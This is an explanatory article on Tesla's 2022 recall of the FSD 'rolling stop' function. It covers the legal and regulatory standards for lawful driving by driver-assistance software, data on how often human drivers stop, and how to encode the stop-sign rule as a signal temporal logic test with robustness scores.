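# Rolling stops and other unlawful driving by driver-assistance software: how it is detected and why correct driving is hard to specify

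## The 2022 rolling-stop recall and the background it needs

A driver-assistance system is software that steers a car and controls its speed while a person watches the road and remains responsible for the driving. Traffic law covers much of what the software does, including whether it stops at a sign, how fast it goes, and which lane it turns from. The software sometimes breaks the law, which may be because it misinterpreted its surroundings or because its makers wanted it to drive that way.

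Tesla deliberately built a "rolling stop" function into Full Self-Driving (FSD), its driver-assistance system. The function let the car pass slowly through an all-way stop (an intersection where every approach has a stop sign) without fully stopping. It was part of the first FSD "Beta" release, which Tesla began letting selected customers try on public roads in October 2020. In January 2022, after two meetings with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US agency that investigates vehicle safety defects, Tesla agreed to remove the function from 53,822 cars. The removal was a formal recall, number 22V-037. A recall obliges the maker to remedy a safety defect, and for software the remedy can be an over-the-air update.

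### The seven conditions

A manufacturer that finds a safety defect has to describe it to NHTSA in writing. Tesla's report, *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 22V-037* (2022), is public and lists seven conditions that all had to hold before the car would roll through a stop sign.

| | Condition | Kind of fact |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The driver has enabled the function in the FSD Beta profile settings | Setting |
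| 2 | The car is approaching an all-way stop | Map fact |
| 3 | The car is travelling below 5.6 mph | The car's own speed |
| 4 | The car detects no "relevant" moving cars near the intersection | Perception |
| 5 | The car detects no "relevant" pedestrians or cyclists near the intersection | Perception |
| 6 | The car has "sufficient visibility" on the approach | Perception |
| 7 | Every road into the intersection has a speed limit of 30 mph or less | Map fact |

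The car made a full stop if any of the seven conditions failed, and otherwise rolled through at between 0.1 and 5.6 mph. The upper limit equals 2.5 metres per second, or 9 km/h, which is a jogging pace. Tesla's engineers probably set it in metres per second, since it is a round number in metric units.

The label "map fact" fits conditions 2 and 7 only loosely. A map can hold this information, but Tesla did not specify in the filing whether the car took it from a stored map or from signs that its cameras saw. Either source can be wrong, since a map may be out of date or a camera may miss a sign. *Tesla Recalls 54,000 Cars With FSD Beta for Rolling Through Stop Signs* (Stumpf, 2022) pointed out that the whole list assumes that the car recognises its surroundings correctly. If a parked van hides a cyclist, the software finds no cyclist, treats condition 5 as met, and lets the car roll on when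 a full stop would have given it another second to look. Condition 6 guards against this only as far as the software can tell that something blocks its view.

The conditions also depend heavily on the words "relevant", "near" and "sufficient", but Tesla attached no distance or threshold to any of them. An observer with a roadside camera could check the car's speed, the signs and the posted limits, but could not tell whether the software had followed its own rule about pedestrians. None of the seven conditions concerns what state law requires.

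### From release to removal

Tesla released firmware 2020.40.4.10, which introduced the function, to a small early-access group on October 20, 2020. It "went mostly unnoticed", according to Lambert in *Tesla is hit by ‘safety recall’ of all Full Self-Driving Beta cars*.

A year later, Tesla added driving profiles to FSD Beta in version 10.3, dated October 24, 2021. These settings let the driver choose how boldly the software drives. The release notes, reproduced in Not a Tesla App's *Update 2021.36.5.2 (FSD 10.3)* (2021), list "behaviors like rolling stops" among the things the profiles control, along with following distance, lane changes and the response to yellow lights. *Tesla FSD Now Has Selectable Modes* (Nedelea, 2022) reproduces the car's on-screen descriptions of the three profiles. Chill meant a larger following distance and fewer lane changes made for speed. The descriptions of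 Average and Assertive both stated that the car "may perform rolling stops". Not a Tesla App, which followed Tesla's software closely, misread that notice and told its readers that it meant optional stops, such as the one before pulling out of a driveway, and not stop signs.

Several news reports, including Stumpf's, date the function to October 2021, when the profiles arrived, but Tesla's chronology in its filing to NHTSA dates it to October 2020. Condition 1 refers to profile settings that Tesla added only in October 2021, and the company did not explain what, if anything, a driver had to switch on before then.

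Claims Journal reported that the number of FSD Beta cars in the United States rose from a few thousand at the end of September 2021 to nearly 60,000 in late January 2022. On January 9, a post mocking the Assertive profile appeared on Twitter, one of several reactions there. NHTSA met with Tesla the next day, when the rolling-stop function had been on public roads for almost fifteen months. By January 11 the general press was covering the matter. Axios' *Your Tesla could drive like a jerk* (2022) described software that owners could set to drive aggressively "even to the point of bending rules". NHTSA and Tesla met again on January 19, and Tesla decided on the recall on January 20, ten days after the first meeting.

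The remedy was firmware 2021.44.30.15, which disabled the function. Tesla planned to send it over the air from early February. For cars that came into a workshop, Tesla's *Update Vehicle Firmware To Remove Rolling Stop Functionality From Full Self-Driving (Beta)* (2022) instructed technicians to look for the FSD Beta switch on the touchscreen, read the version number, and update the car if the number was too low. This procedure confirms the software version without driving the car up to a stop sign.

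Tesla told NHTSA that, as of January 27, 2022, it knew of no crashes, injuries, deaths, warranty claims or field reports connected with the function. Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, went further, writing on Twitter that "there were no safety issues." In the post, which The Next Web reprinted, he said the car "simply slowed to ~2 mph" and continued if the view was clear and nobody was there. His figure and the 5.6 mph in the filing can both be right if 2 mph was a typical speed and 5.6 mph was the maximum. A car moving at 5.6 mph has nearly eight times the kinetic energy it has at 2 mph.

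The lack of known crashes is weak evidence either way. For most of those fifteen months only a few thousand cars had the software, and Tesla did not report in the filing how many all-way stops they had approached or rolled through. Evaluators call this count of chances to break a rule the exposure. Without it, nobody can tell whether the function was safe or just rarely used.

### A fault in the specification

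In November 2021, two months before the rolling-stop decision, Tesla recalled nearly 12,000 cars because a communication error could cause false collision warnings or sudden emergency braking. Tesla had not designed the software to do this, so an engineer could find the fault by comparing the software with its design.

The rolling stop followed Tesla's specification. Tesla wrote in its filing to NHTSA that the function "is designed to" take the car through the intersection without a complete stop, and that 100 per cent of the recalled cars had the defect. A Tesla enthusiast defending the company on Twitter correctly wrote, "this was by design! not a mistake". A tester who checked the cars against Tesla's specification would have passed every rolling stop that met the seven conditions. The tester would have found the failure only by applying an outside standard, such as the wording of traffic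 law or an estimate of collision risk.

There was little doubt that rolling stops were illegal. The Associated Press, in *Tesla Recall* (2022), reported that police in most states ticket drivers who disregard stop signs, and that a spokesman for the Governors Highway Safety Association, which represents state highway safety offices, knew of no state that allowed rolling stops. People disagree about whether the text of the law is the right standard for software, given how people actually drive. Laing (2022), in *Two U.S. Senators raise concerns over a Tesla feature*, reported that Richard Blumenthal and Ed Markey objected to Tesla's "design choices" and told Musk that the company should not build features that ignore the rules of the road.

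The rolling-stop function was part of the driving policy, the software that turns a description of the scene into braking, steering and acceleration. The perception software produces that description, which might include a stop sign twenty metres ahead and an empty crossing. A Tesla with the rolling-stop function could detect the sign correctly and still not stop, so better cameras would not have prevented the rolling stops. Owners can also choose a driving profile, which adjusts the policy within limits that the maker has set, so two identical cars may behave differently at the same empty crossing.

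In 2022 Tesla could write the behaviour down as seven conditions and switch it off, but that is not always possible. Tesla describes the software in version 15 of FSD, whose release began in November 2026, as an "end-to-end driving network", according to *Tesla FSD v15 starts rolling out in US* (2026). The phrase usually means a trained network that goes from camera images to driving without hand-written rules in between. If such a network has learned a habit from examples, there is no list of conditions to delete. Version 15 still has the profiles, which are mentioned in the release notes in Teslarati's *Tesla Full Self-Driving v15 rollout begins*.

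### Who answers for the driving

Engineers and regulators sort driving software into levels by how much of the driving task is left to the human. NHTSA's *Levels of Automation* runs from 0 to 5. At Level 2, the system steers and controls speed at the same time, but the driver remains fully responsible; the agency's summary is "You drive, you monitor." At Level 3, the system does all the driving, but the driver must take over when prompted. A Level 4 system needs no human driver within a limited service area, and a Level 5 system would need none anywhere. "Driver-assistance system" here means a Level 2 system. Software at Levels 3 to 5 is called an automated driving system, and the driverless taxis now on some city streets are Level 4.

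FSD is a Level 2 system despite its name. Tesla told California regulators that the Beta was Level 2, according to Stumpf, and drivers using version 15 must still watch the road at all times. Under the Alliance for Automotive Innovation's *Levels of Automation*, the driver of a Level 2 car must be ready to take control "with or without warning".

When a Level 2 car rolls through a stop sign, the driver may be the one who has broken the law, although Tesla's engineers chose the speed and the conditions for doing so. If an attentive driver brakes in time, the car makes an ordinary stop, and a record of its speed alone will not show that the software was about to roll through. In a driverless taxi, nobody is at the wheel to correct the software or receive a ticket.

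State and local police, not NHTSA, enforce traffic law. NHTSA cannot fine a driver for rolling through a stop sign or a carmaker for writing software that does so. It also does not approve driving software before sale, because companies test and certify their own vehicles, as NHTSA explains to consumers. But the agency can act against safety defects, and it interprets that power broadly. Under its enforcement bulletin, which is non-binding guidance, software counts as vehicle equipment, including updates sent after sale (NHTSA, 2016). If the maker does not act, the agency can order a recall once it has established two things.

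NHTSA must first show a defect, which can be a defect in design. If the cause of a problem is unknown, the agency checks the performance record for a "significant number of failures", which means only more than a trivial number. If the cause is known, as it was with the rolling stop, a software defect exists even if nothing has yet gone wrong on the road. The agency must then show that the defect poses an unreasonable risk to safety, based on the crashes and injuries it is likely to cause. If the hazard is serious enough, a very small expected number is sufficient. On this reading, Tesla's clean crash record did not settle the matter. Tesla also could not rely on the driver's duty to supervise, because NHTSA holds that a design that fails to allow for foreseeable driver inattention may itself pose an unreasonable risk.

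Neither step refers to illegality. Accordingly, Tesla's filing describes the danger as a possible increase in "the risk of collision" and does not mention traffic law. In its public statement on the recall, quoted by Claims Journal, NHTSA likewise spoke of defects that pose unreasonable risks, "including intentional design choices that are unsafe". Because Tesla made the recall decision itself, NHTSA never had to prove that rolling through an apparently empty crossing at 5.6 mph is unreasonably dangerous. The recall therefore shows that a regulator can get such a function removed, but not how dangerous the function was.

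Problems at stop signs continued after the 2022 recall. In February 2023 Tesla recalled all 362,758 cars with FSD Beta, and Fortune (2023) listed failure to stop completely at stop signs among the reasons. In October 2025 NHTSA opened an investigation of 2.9 million Teslas over reports of cars running red lights and driving on the wrong side of the road, according to Ott's *Tesla granted more time in US investigation into its self-driving tech*.

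Someone evaluating such software first chooses whether to judge it by the text of the law, the habits of human drivers, or the risk of collision. The evaluator then writes that standard as a test a computer can run, starting with stop signs and moving on to turns, lane choice and places where two rules conflict. When a car fails the test, the evaluator looks for the cause, which may be a setting, a coded rule or a learned behaviour. The next step is to measure how often violations occur, using recorded drives and simulations, and to compare that rate with how often people commit the same offence. The last step is the repair, which involves regulators again and requires a check that the new software actually stops.

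## Choosing the standard: traffic law, human habit or collision risk

Suppose a car under software control slows to 5 mph at an all-way stop and drives on, with nobody else there. This violates traffic law, but an evaluator who judges the car by what drivers usually do would consider it normal, because most people roll through empty intersections too. An evaluator concerned with collision risk can't judge the car from a recording of this one drive. They need to know how often such rolls lead to collisions, and good figures for that are hard to find.

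### What the law requires

Section 22450 of California's Vehicle Code, reproduced in Justia's *2024 California Code* (2024), requires a driver approaching a stop sign at an intersection to stop at the limit line, if there is one. "Limit line" is California's term for a stop line, and Justia's *2011 California Code* (2011) defines it as a solid white line 12 to 24 inches wide. If there is no line, the driver must stop before entering the crosswalk on the near side. If there is no crosswalk either, the driver must stop "at the entrance to the intersecting roadway".

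The rule governs where a car stops as well as whether it stops. A car that first comes to rest with its nose over the limit line has broken it. The section makes no exception for an empty intersection. It sets no minimum time, so a car that stops for a quarter of a second complies as fully as one that stops for three seconds.

The section also does not define "stop" or mention a speed. Shouse Law, a California law firm, reads the word as a complete stop and says that a driver who rolls through at 3 mph with no traffic around still commits a violation. On that reading, the function that Tesla removed in recall 22V-037 broke California law whenever it operated there, even at its lowest speed of 0.1 mph, which an observer could hardly have distinguished from a stop.

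Other states require drivers to stop in a different place. Section 257.649 of Michigan's Vehicle Code also refers to the crosswalk and the stop line, but where there is neither, the driver must stop at the nearest point that gives a clear view of approaching traffic. An evaluator could mark California's stopping place on an aerial photograph, after deciding where the cross street begins at a rounded corner, but Michigan's depends on whether hedges or parked vans block the view and on the height of the driver's eyes (or the car's cameras). A car that stops behind a tall hedge at an unmarked corner could comply with California's rule but not Michigan's.

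### How often people stop

In *Compliance with Legal Regulations*, Feest reported on drivers he had watched at three stop signs in Berkeley, California, in the 1960s, when section 22450 had almost the same wording as today. Unlike many counts, his excluded drivers who had waited for cross traffic, because they may have stopped to avoid a collision rather than to obey the sign.

Of the remaining 391 drivers, 14 per cent came to a full stop, 62 per cent made what Feest called a rolling stop (very slow), 21 per cent slowed slightly, and 4 per cent did not slow at all. But 78 per cent of the 72 drivers who met cross traffic stopped fully. The psychologist Floyd Allport had published a similar figure in 1934, 75.5 per cent of 2,114 drivers, and he had counted only drivers who met cross traffic. Textbooks then used Allport's figure as evidence that most people conform to rules.

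Later counts vary widely. BikePortland (2014) did an informal count in Portland, Oregon, using the legal "complete stop" as its threshold, and found that 38 per cent of car users and 71 per cent of cyclists failed to stop. *Stop Sign Compliance*, a list of such studies on a cycling-law website, includes two by the psychologist Stuart McKelvie. In the first, from 1986, a car had to stand still for two seconds to count as stopped, which is stricter than the law. The second, with L. A. Schamer in 1988, found 15 per cent compliance when no other vehicles were present.

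| Count | Conditions | What counted as stopping | Share who stopped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feest, Berkeley | 391 drivers, no cross traffic | Full stop | 14% |
| Feest, same drivers | No cross traffic | Full stop or very slow roll | 76% |
| Feest, Berkeley | 72 drivers, cross traffic | Full stop | 78% |
| BikePortland, Portland | Car users, all times and places together | Legal "complete stop" | 62% |
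| McKelvie, 1986 | Drivers at stop signs | Stationary for two seconds | 24.1% |
| McKelvie and Schamer, 1988 | No other vehicles | Complete halt | 15% |

The first two rows describe the same people on the same streets. The share who "stopped" is 76 per cent if a very slow roll counts as a stop and 14 per cent if it doesn't.

The amount of cross traffic affects the measured stopping rate nearly as much as the definition does. If *c* is the share of drivers who meet cross traffic, Feest's figures give an overall stopping rate of 0.78*c* + 0.15(1 − *c*), where 0.15 is the rate among the 169 drivers without cross traffic in that comparison. In his sample *c* was 0.30, and the overall rate was 34 per cent. At a busier crossing where 70 per cent of drivers met cross traffic, the formula gives 59 per cent, even if drivers respond to traffic in the same way. A single figure for all traffic, like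 Portland's 62 per cent, is therefore weak evidence of how often people stop when the road is clear.

Where a car stops also complicates measurement. San Francisco's transport agency, SFMTA, has its counters record "partial" compliance when a driver comes to a complete stop but is over the stop line or on the crosswalk. An analyst can measure obedience to section 22450 more closely by not counting these drivers as compliant, because including them measures only whether the car stopped.

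Tesla's function should be compared with drivers who had no cross traffic, because the software rolled only when it detected no relevant moving cars near the crossing. Judged by human habit, a car passing at no more than 5.6 mph would probably belong with the 62 per cent in Berkeley who rolled very slowly, although Feest attached no speeds to his categories.

It is less clear which humans should set that norm. Drivers with a passenger came to a full stop about twice as often as drivers alone (21 against 10 per cent). The rate also ranged from 11 per cent at the sign with the worst view to 20 per cent at the one with the widest. Feest warned that three arbitrarily chosen intersections could hardly represent even Berkeley. "As people drive" therefore can't be tested as a standard until it specifies a place, a traffic condition and a group of drivers.

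### What a full stop adds to safety

To judge rolling stops by collision risk, an evaluator needs to know how many extra collisions result from, say, a million slow rolls through intersections that look empty. Crash totals can't provide that figure without a count of the rolls that ended harmlessly, and a crash recorded as "failed to stop" may involve a driver going 4 mph or 40. NBC Connecticut's *Reckless on our Roads* reports that the frequency of crashes at stop-sign intersections "hasn't really been studied", though this comes from a search by the station's reporters, not a review of the research. Engineers have studied crashes at stop signs for other purposes, such as deciding whether painted lines help.

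A car rolling at 5.6 mph covers 2.5 metres per second. If the software takes half a second to react and then brakes at 3 metres per second squared, the car stops in about 2.3 metres. It can therefore stop quickly for a hazard the software has detected, and the danger comes from hazards it has not yet detected. A cyclist riding at 15 mph covers 6.7 metres per second, so waiting one second at the line can be enough to bring a hidden cyclist into view.

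That benefit depends on the driver being able to see the cross street from where the car stops. At the Berkeley crossing with the poorest view, drivers had to move well into the intersection before they could look along the cross street, and Feest gave this as the reason so few of them stopped at the sign. A full stop at the line there still protects people on the crosswalk, but the driver then has to creep forward and look again.

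A full stop also makes it easier for other people to tell what a car will do. At an all-way stop, drivers usually go in order of arrival and watch each other to see who has yielded. If a car is still moving at 5 mph, a pedestrian at the kerb has to guess whether it will stop or go first.

The closest thing to a test of lawful rolling stops comes from cycling. In 1982, Idaho passed a law that lets cyclists treat stop signs as yield signs, and other states began to copy it in 2017. Planetizen's *Research* (2024) describes an Oregon State University study, led by David Hurwitz, that put cyclists and drivers in linked simulators. After the researchers explained the law, cyclists preferred to yield and went through intersections faster. *'Rolling Stop' Laws for Bicyclists Are Safe, Study Suggests* (Thompson, 2024) reports that both cyclists and drivers behaved safely after that explanation.

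This is modest evidence even for bicycles, because the researchers measured behaviour in a simulator rather than crashes on streets. It applies poorly to cars. A 90 kg rider and bicycle moving at 10 mph have about a sixth of the kinetic energy of an 1,800 kg car at 5.6 mph. A cyclist who misjudges a crossing is usually the one who gets hurt, whereas a driver's mistake tends to hurt somebody outside the car. Cyclists also sit close to the front of their vehicle, with no roof pillars blocking their view. The people in the simulator had learned that rolling was allowed, while the people around a Tesla in 2021 had good reason to expect it to stop.

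### Human-like or strictly lawful driving

One argument for letting software roll through stop signs is that a full stop can cause a rear-end collision. Drivers who have seen most people roll through quiet stop signs may assume that the car in front will keep moving while they look left and right for cross traffic. If it stops completely, they may hit it. Supporters add that rolling is more comfortable for passengers and keeps traffic flowing. A respondent to a British government consultation made a similar argument, warning that automated vehicles that seem too cautious could provoke human drivers into driving more aggressively.

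A car that brakes gently from 2.5 metres per second to zero, at 2 metres per second squared, and then speeds up again at the same rate loses 1.25 seconds compared with one that rolls through at a steady speed. A one-second wait brings the delay to a little over two seconds per sign. Software can also brake earlier and more smoothly, which gives the driver behind more warning. It is plausible that full stops lead to more rear-end collisions, but the size of the effect is unknown without a count of how often, per thousand stops, cars that stop fully are hit from behind compared with cars that roll.

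Those who want strict compliance point out that any such exception, like Tesla's seven conditions, works only if the software perceives its surroundings correctly. Others reply that a car that stops must still use the same cameras to decide when to go, so it can stop and then hit a cyclist in plain view whom the software fails to recognise. That is true of persistent recognition failures, but stopping does help when the error is temporary, such as when the view is briefly blocked.

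Another reason for caution is that a maker's choice affects every car that runs the software, while a person who rolls through stop signs affects only the places where they drive. If the choice is bad for some type of crossing, all the cars will make the same mistake there. Good choices and fixes spread the same way, but the maker needs evidence that a choice is good before putting it in every car.

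Idaho's legislature could change the law for cyclists, but a carmaker cannot make its own exceptions. Official tolerance of rolling stops, the usual justification, doesn't give it that power. Feest found that only 617 of the 22,158 citations that Berkeley issued for moving violations in 1966 were for stop signs, and he thought one could argue that the "living law" permitted a rolling stop. But a police officer who tolerates a rolling stop is making a decision about one driver on one occasion. That doesn't permit a manufacturer to plan violations in advance, least of all in a driver-assistance system, where the person behind the wheel may get the ticket.

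The stricter standard is easier to justify at stop signs. The car can nearly always make a full stop, which takes about two seconds and helps with the errors that the software is least able to detect. Choosing a standard for speed is harder, because a car that keeps to the limit may be slower than the surrounding traffic for a whole journey.

### How regulators word the standard

Britain's standard for self-driving vehicles is based on careful and competent human drivers rather than average ones. The Automated Vehicles Act 2024, which does not apply to driver-assistance systems, sets a "self-driving test" that a vehicle passes only if it can travel autonomously both safely and legally. The Act also requires ministers to write safety principles aimed at safety at least equal to that of "careful and competent human drivers". The Department for Transport's *Public perceptions of the safety of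 automated vehicles* notes that this phrase is already a legal benchmark for judging human driving.

The government published its draft of those principles on 17 June 2026 in the consultation *Automated vehicles* (2026). The consultation closed on 9 September, according to CMS's *UK Government consults on safety principles for automated vehicles* (2026). The draft sets the standard at "equivalent to" careful and competent drivers, the lower of the two levels the Act allows, and treats it as a minimum. Officials argued that nobody had defined a higher standard in measurable terms, and that requiring one would delay vehicles likely to make roads safer.

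Britain's law commissions had earlier suggested two other standards. One was to be as safe as a driver who never causes an accident through their own fault, and the other was to be safer than the average driver. Either would have made crashes the main measure of a vehicle's driving. The government also considered a numerical target, such as a set percentage fewer collisions than human drivers have. It decided against one because Britain had too few automated vehicles on its roads to produce statistically meaningful results, and because collision figures become available only after a vehicle has been authorised.

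The draft describes behaviour instead. Principle 1 is that self-driving vehicles should follow traffic law and the Highway Code, Britain's official guide to road rules. A rolling stop breaches this principle, however many human drivers do the same. Under Principle 10, developers who use human driving data or compare their vehicles with human drivers should use data sufficiently representative of British drivers who are unimpaired and undistracted and who "follow traffic rules". A developer who applied the last condition strictly to a sample like Feest's would have to discard about 86 per cent of the drivers at clear crossings.

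The government's call for evidence produced no clear definition of "careful and competent" driving, and members of the public in its workshops found the words ambiguous. The Dutch vehicle authority, RDW, is considering a more concrete version for automated lane-keeping, a driver good enough to enter the national training programme for driving examiners. The United Nations uses almost the same benchmark in its new regulation for automated driving systems. Governments adopted the regulation in June 2026, and GlobalAutoRegs (2026), a site that tracks vehicle rules, lists it as number 185.

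Driver-assistance systems come under a different text, UNECE's *UN Regulation No 171* (2024), which countries applying UN vehicle rules use to approve such systems before sale. The United States does not use that approval process. The regulation has three strengths of wording:

- "Shall" marks something the system must always do.
- "Shall aim to" marks something it should generally do, although circumstances may prevent it.
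- "Shall be designed to" marks something that inspectors check mainly by examining the design, because it is hard to verify on the road.

Under the UNECE regulation, a system that initiates a manoeuvre "shall be designed to follow the national traffic rules". When the driver initiates the manoeuvre, the system only assists and does not ensure that it is lawful. UNECE acknowledges in the introduction that full compliance may not be possible because rules differ so much between countries, and treats the driver's supervision as making up for this. Systems must also aim not to disrupt the flow of traffic, but in a "safety-oriented way".

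Under the regulation, the system "shall be designed to respond" to stop signs as its lane requires. "Respond" is weaker than "stop", and a maker could argue that slowing to 5 mph is a response. The clause also appears among the requirements for manoeuvres such as turns and roundabouts. The regulation defines a manoeuvre as a change of path that takes the car at least partly out of its lane or direction of travel, so, read literally, it is doubtful whether driving straight across an intersection counts as one.

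The original text of the regulation is much stricter about speed. A system must not let the driver set a default offset above the speed limit, such as "always 5 mph over". The driver may still choose a maximum speed above the limit that the system has determined, but the car must then show a signal once it exceeds that limit. Manufacturers must report each year the percentage of distance driven with such a setting. These rules prevent the software from speeding by default but let the driver decide each time whether to speed.

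Checking the design would probably have caught Tesla's rolling stop, but it is less likely to catch a habit that a driving policy has learned from examples.

In June 2026, governments expanded what these systems may do by adopting the "02 series" of amendments to the regulation, as GlobalAutoRegs' *Highlights from WP.29 AC.1, AC.2 and AC.3 (June 2026)* (2026) records. The original text had left the detailed requirements for system-initiated manoeuvres blank. GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R171* (2026) reproduces the debate on the draft, in which Norway's representative objected that more hands-off driving and more system-initiated manoeuvres could bring driver assistance too close to automated driving. China's representative asked for evidence that the earlier versions had been safe enough. The chair of the drafting group replied that each new series added uses and was not meant to correct safety deficiencies.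 As the software initiates more manoeuvres, the duty to design it for national traffic rules covers more of the driving, and fewer violations can count as the driver's choice.

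## Turning the stop-sign rule into a test a computer can run

A computer can check a stop only if someone has written the rule as a condition on numbers in the drive record, such as speed and position. Esterle, Gressenbuch and Knoll (2020) split this work into two tasks in *Formalizing Traffic Rules for Machine Interpretability*. Codification means writing a sentence of law as a logical formula, and concretization means deciding what its terms refer to. The formula for "stop before the line" is short, but deciding what "stop" and "before" mean in metres and seconds is harder because the statutes mostly leave that open.

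### Five quantities

Two of the quantities come from the recording. The speed *v* is in metres per second. The distance *d* runs from the front bumper to the stop line, in metres, and becomes negative once the bumper has crossed the line. The evaluator chooses the other three:

- *e*, the speed below which the car counts as standing still
- *D*, the greatest distance before the line at which a stop still counts
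- *h*, the time for which the car must stand still

The threshold *e* must be above zero because the measured speed of even a parked car is rarely exactly zero. *Formalization of Intersection Traffic Rules in Temporal Logic* (2022) sets *e* to 0.1 m/s, *D* to 1.0 m and *h* to 3.0 s in a German version of the rule. Maierhofer, Moosbrugger and Althoff worked from Germany's traffic regulations, court decisions, legal commentary and advice from lawyers, but they list all three figures as "user-defined parameters".

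These figures affect which stops pass. A driver who stops at a Californian limit line for two seconds obeys the statute but fails the test if *h* is three seconds. A driver who stops for five seconds with the bumper 1.2 metres short of the line also fails, because *D* is one metre. The threshold *e*, by contrast, can let a moving car pass. A Tesla rolling at 0.045 m/s, the removed function's lowest speed, counts as stationary if *e* is 0.1 m/s. It would cover only 13 centimetres in three seconds, so the error hardly matters for safety.

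### Writing the rule in signal temporal logic

Under the rule, the car must at some point on the approach keep its speed below *e* and its front bumper between 0 and *D* metres before the line for *h* continuous seconds.

Signal temporal logic (STL) is a formal language for statements of this kind. Maler and Nickovic introduced it in 2004, according to the survey *Temporal logics and formal synthesis for robot planning and control* (2026). It extends an older language, linear temporal logic (LTL), which can express the order of events but not durations in seconds. STL adds those durations and works directly on measured signals such as speed.

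The smallest piece of an STL formula is a predicate, a true-or-false statement computed from the data, such as *v* < *e*. The symbols ∧ ("and"), ¬ ("not") and → ("if … then") combine predicates, and three further operators deal with time:

- G, "globally": G φ is true if φ holds at every moment from now on. With a subscript, Gₕ φ covers only the next *h* seconds.
- F, "eventually": F φ is true if φ holds at one moment or more from now on.
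- U, "until": φ U ψ is true if ψ holds at some moment and φ holds at every moment before it.

The stop-sign rule for one approach is then:

F Gₕ ( *v* < *e* ∧ 0 ≤ *d* ≤ *D* )

The condition in brackets is that the car is standing still in the right place. Gₕ requires that condition to last for *h* seconds, and F allows this period to begin at any time during the approach. Because *d* must not be negative, the full *h* seconds must pass before the bumper crosses the line.

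Both conditions have to be inside the same brackets so that they must hold at the same moment. The formula F (*v* < *e*) ∧ F (0 ≤ *d* ≤ *D*) lets them hold at different moments, so a car would satisfy it by stopping 30 metres back to let out a passenger and then driving over the line at 20 mph.

"Until" is also easy to misuse. Rule 171 of Britain's Highway Code requires drivers to stop behind the line at a stop sign and wait for a safe gap in the traffic. *Extending Urban Multi-Lane Spatial Logic to Formalise Road Junction Rules* (Schwammberger and Alves, 2021) reproduces an LTL version that Alves had written with other colleagues. Under this formula, a car at a stop sign must always stop *until* there is a safe gap that lasts until the car enters the junction. But φ U ψ is also true when ψ holds from the start, even if φ never holds. If a car approaches an empty junction, the safe gap already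 exists and lasts until the car enters, so the car can satisfy the formula with a rolling stop, which Rule 171 forbids.

Adding the condition ¬enter U stopped would repair the formula by requiring the car to stay out of the junction until it has stopped. Schwammberger and Alves also describe a controller that brings the car to a standstill whenever a stop sign is close ahead. A car with that controller would stop properly, but a test based only on the original LTL formula could not distinguish it from a car that rolled through.

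### From one approach to a whole drive

The formula for a single approach works only on a recording that has already been cut into approaches, one for each stop sign. Maierhofer and colleagues wrote their formula for a continuous recording, in metric temporal logic (MTL), a relative of STL that can also express durations. It requires that whenever the car passes the stop line at a stop sign, and no working traffic light controls the intersection, the car has *once* before stood still for three seconds with the line in front of it.

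"Once" is true if its condition held at any point so far in the recording, so on a drive past two stop signs, a proper stop at the first would also count for the second. Maierhofer and colleagues avoid this by assuming that the scene contains only one intersection, and they suggest updating the scene frequently in a real car. An evaluator with an hour of recorded driving has to divide it into scenes with one intersection each or put a time limit on "once". If the limit is too short, a driver who stopped properly and then waited two minutes for a gap in heavy traffic would fail the test.

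The formula can miss a fast car that ignores the sign. It counts the line as "in front" only when the car is within a metre of it, and the car "passes" the line when the line is in front at one time step and no longer in front at the next. With ten samples per second, a car travelling at 13 m/s (29 mph) moves 1.3 metres between samples, so it can be 1.2 metres before the line in one sample and 0.1 metres beyond it in the next. The line is then never "in front", so the formula registers no crossing and the car passes the test. Sampling more often raises the speed at which this can happen. Detecting the crossing from the change of sign in *d* removes the problem.

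### Robustness, with a worked example

A true-or-false verdict is the same for a car that slowed to walking pace and one that never braked. STL can also measure by how much a drive meets or breaks the rule. This number, called robustness, is positive if the drive meets the rule and negative if it breaks it. The survey *Integrating Legal and Logical Specifications in Perception, Prediction, and Planning* (2025) lists this as an advantage of using temporal logic for traffic law.

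The calculation starts with the predicates. The robustness of *v* < *e* at one moment is *e* − *v*, so a car moving at 0.3 m/s with a threshold of 0.5 has a margin of 0.2. The other pieces follow from a few rules:

- "And" takes the lower of the two values, because the weaker condition decides.
- "Not" reverses the sign.
- G takes the lowest value over its period.
- F takes the highest value over its period.

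Suppose a car's speed, sampled every 0.1 seconds near the line, is 2.0, 1.2, 0.6, 0.3, 0.4 and 1.1 m/s. A real car would change speed more gradually, but using six samples keeps the arithmetic short. The car meets the position condition throughout, so only its speed matters.

| Time (s) | *v* (m/s) | 0.1 − *v* | 0.5 − *v* | Lowest 0.5 − *v* over this sample and the next two |
|---|---|---|---|---|
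| 0.0 | 2.0 | −1.9 | −1.5 | −1.5 |
| 0.1 | 1.2 | −1.1 | −0.7 | −0.7 |
| 0.2 | 0.6 | −0.5 | −0.1 | −0.1 |
| 0.3 | 0.3 | −0.2 | +0.2 | −0.6 |
| 0.4 | 0.4 | −0.3 | +0.1 | – |
| 0.5 | 1.1 | −1.0 | −0.6 | – |
| Highest value | | **−0.2** | **+0.2** | **−0.1** |

The rule "the car at some point stops" is F (*v* < *e*), so its robustness is the highest value in the column. The car fails by 0.2 m/s when *e* is 0.1 m/s and passes by 0.2 m/s when *e* is 0.5 m/s. If the evaluator keeps *e* at 0.5 m/s but requires three successive samples below it, written F Gₕ (*v* < *e*) with *h* at 0.2 seconds, the car fails by 0.1 m/s because only two samples in a row were slow enough. If the rule required only two successive samples, the car would pass by 0.1 m/s.

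The car did the same thing each time. California's statute sets neither *e* nor *h*, so it doesn't determine which of these verdicts is right. An evaluator who publishes a violation rate should also publish *e*, *D* and *h*, and preferably the rate for several sets of values.

The last two rows of the final column are empty because the recording ends before three samples are available. *Traffic-Rule-Compliant Trajectory Repair via Satisfiability Modulo Theories and Reachability Analysis* (2024) notes that the standard definition assumes a recording long enough for every operator in the formula. A dashcam clip that begins two seconds before the car crosses the line can't show whether the car stood still for three seconds.

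A drive met the formula if its robustness is above zero and violated it if its robustness is below zero, as *Average-based Robustness for Continuous-Time Signal Temporal Logic* (2019) explains. A robustness of exactly zero could mean either. This is another reason to make *e* positive, because under a rule that required *v* ≤ 0, even a stationary car would have a robustness of zero.

The size of the score is less informative than its sign. Since G and F keep only the lowest or highest value, very different drives can get the same score, as *LogSTOP* (2025) shows with its own examples. With *e* at 0.1 m/s, a car that touches 0.3 m/s for an instant and a car that creeps at 0.3 m/s for two seconds both score −0.2 on "at some point stops", though the second driver had much more time to look. The 2019 work on average-based robustness proposes replacing the extremes with averages, which would give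 these two drives different scores.

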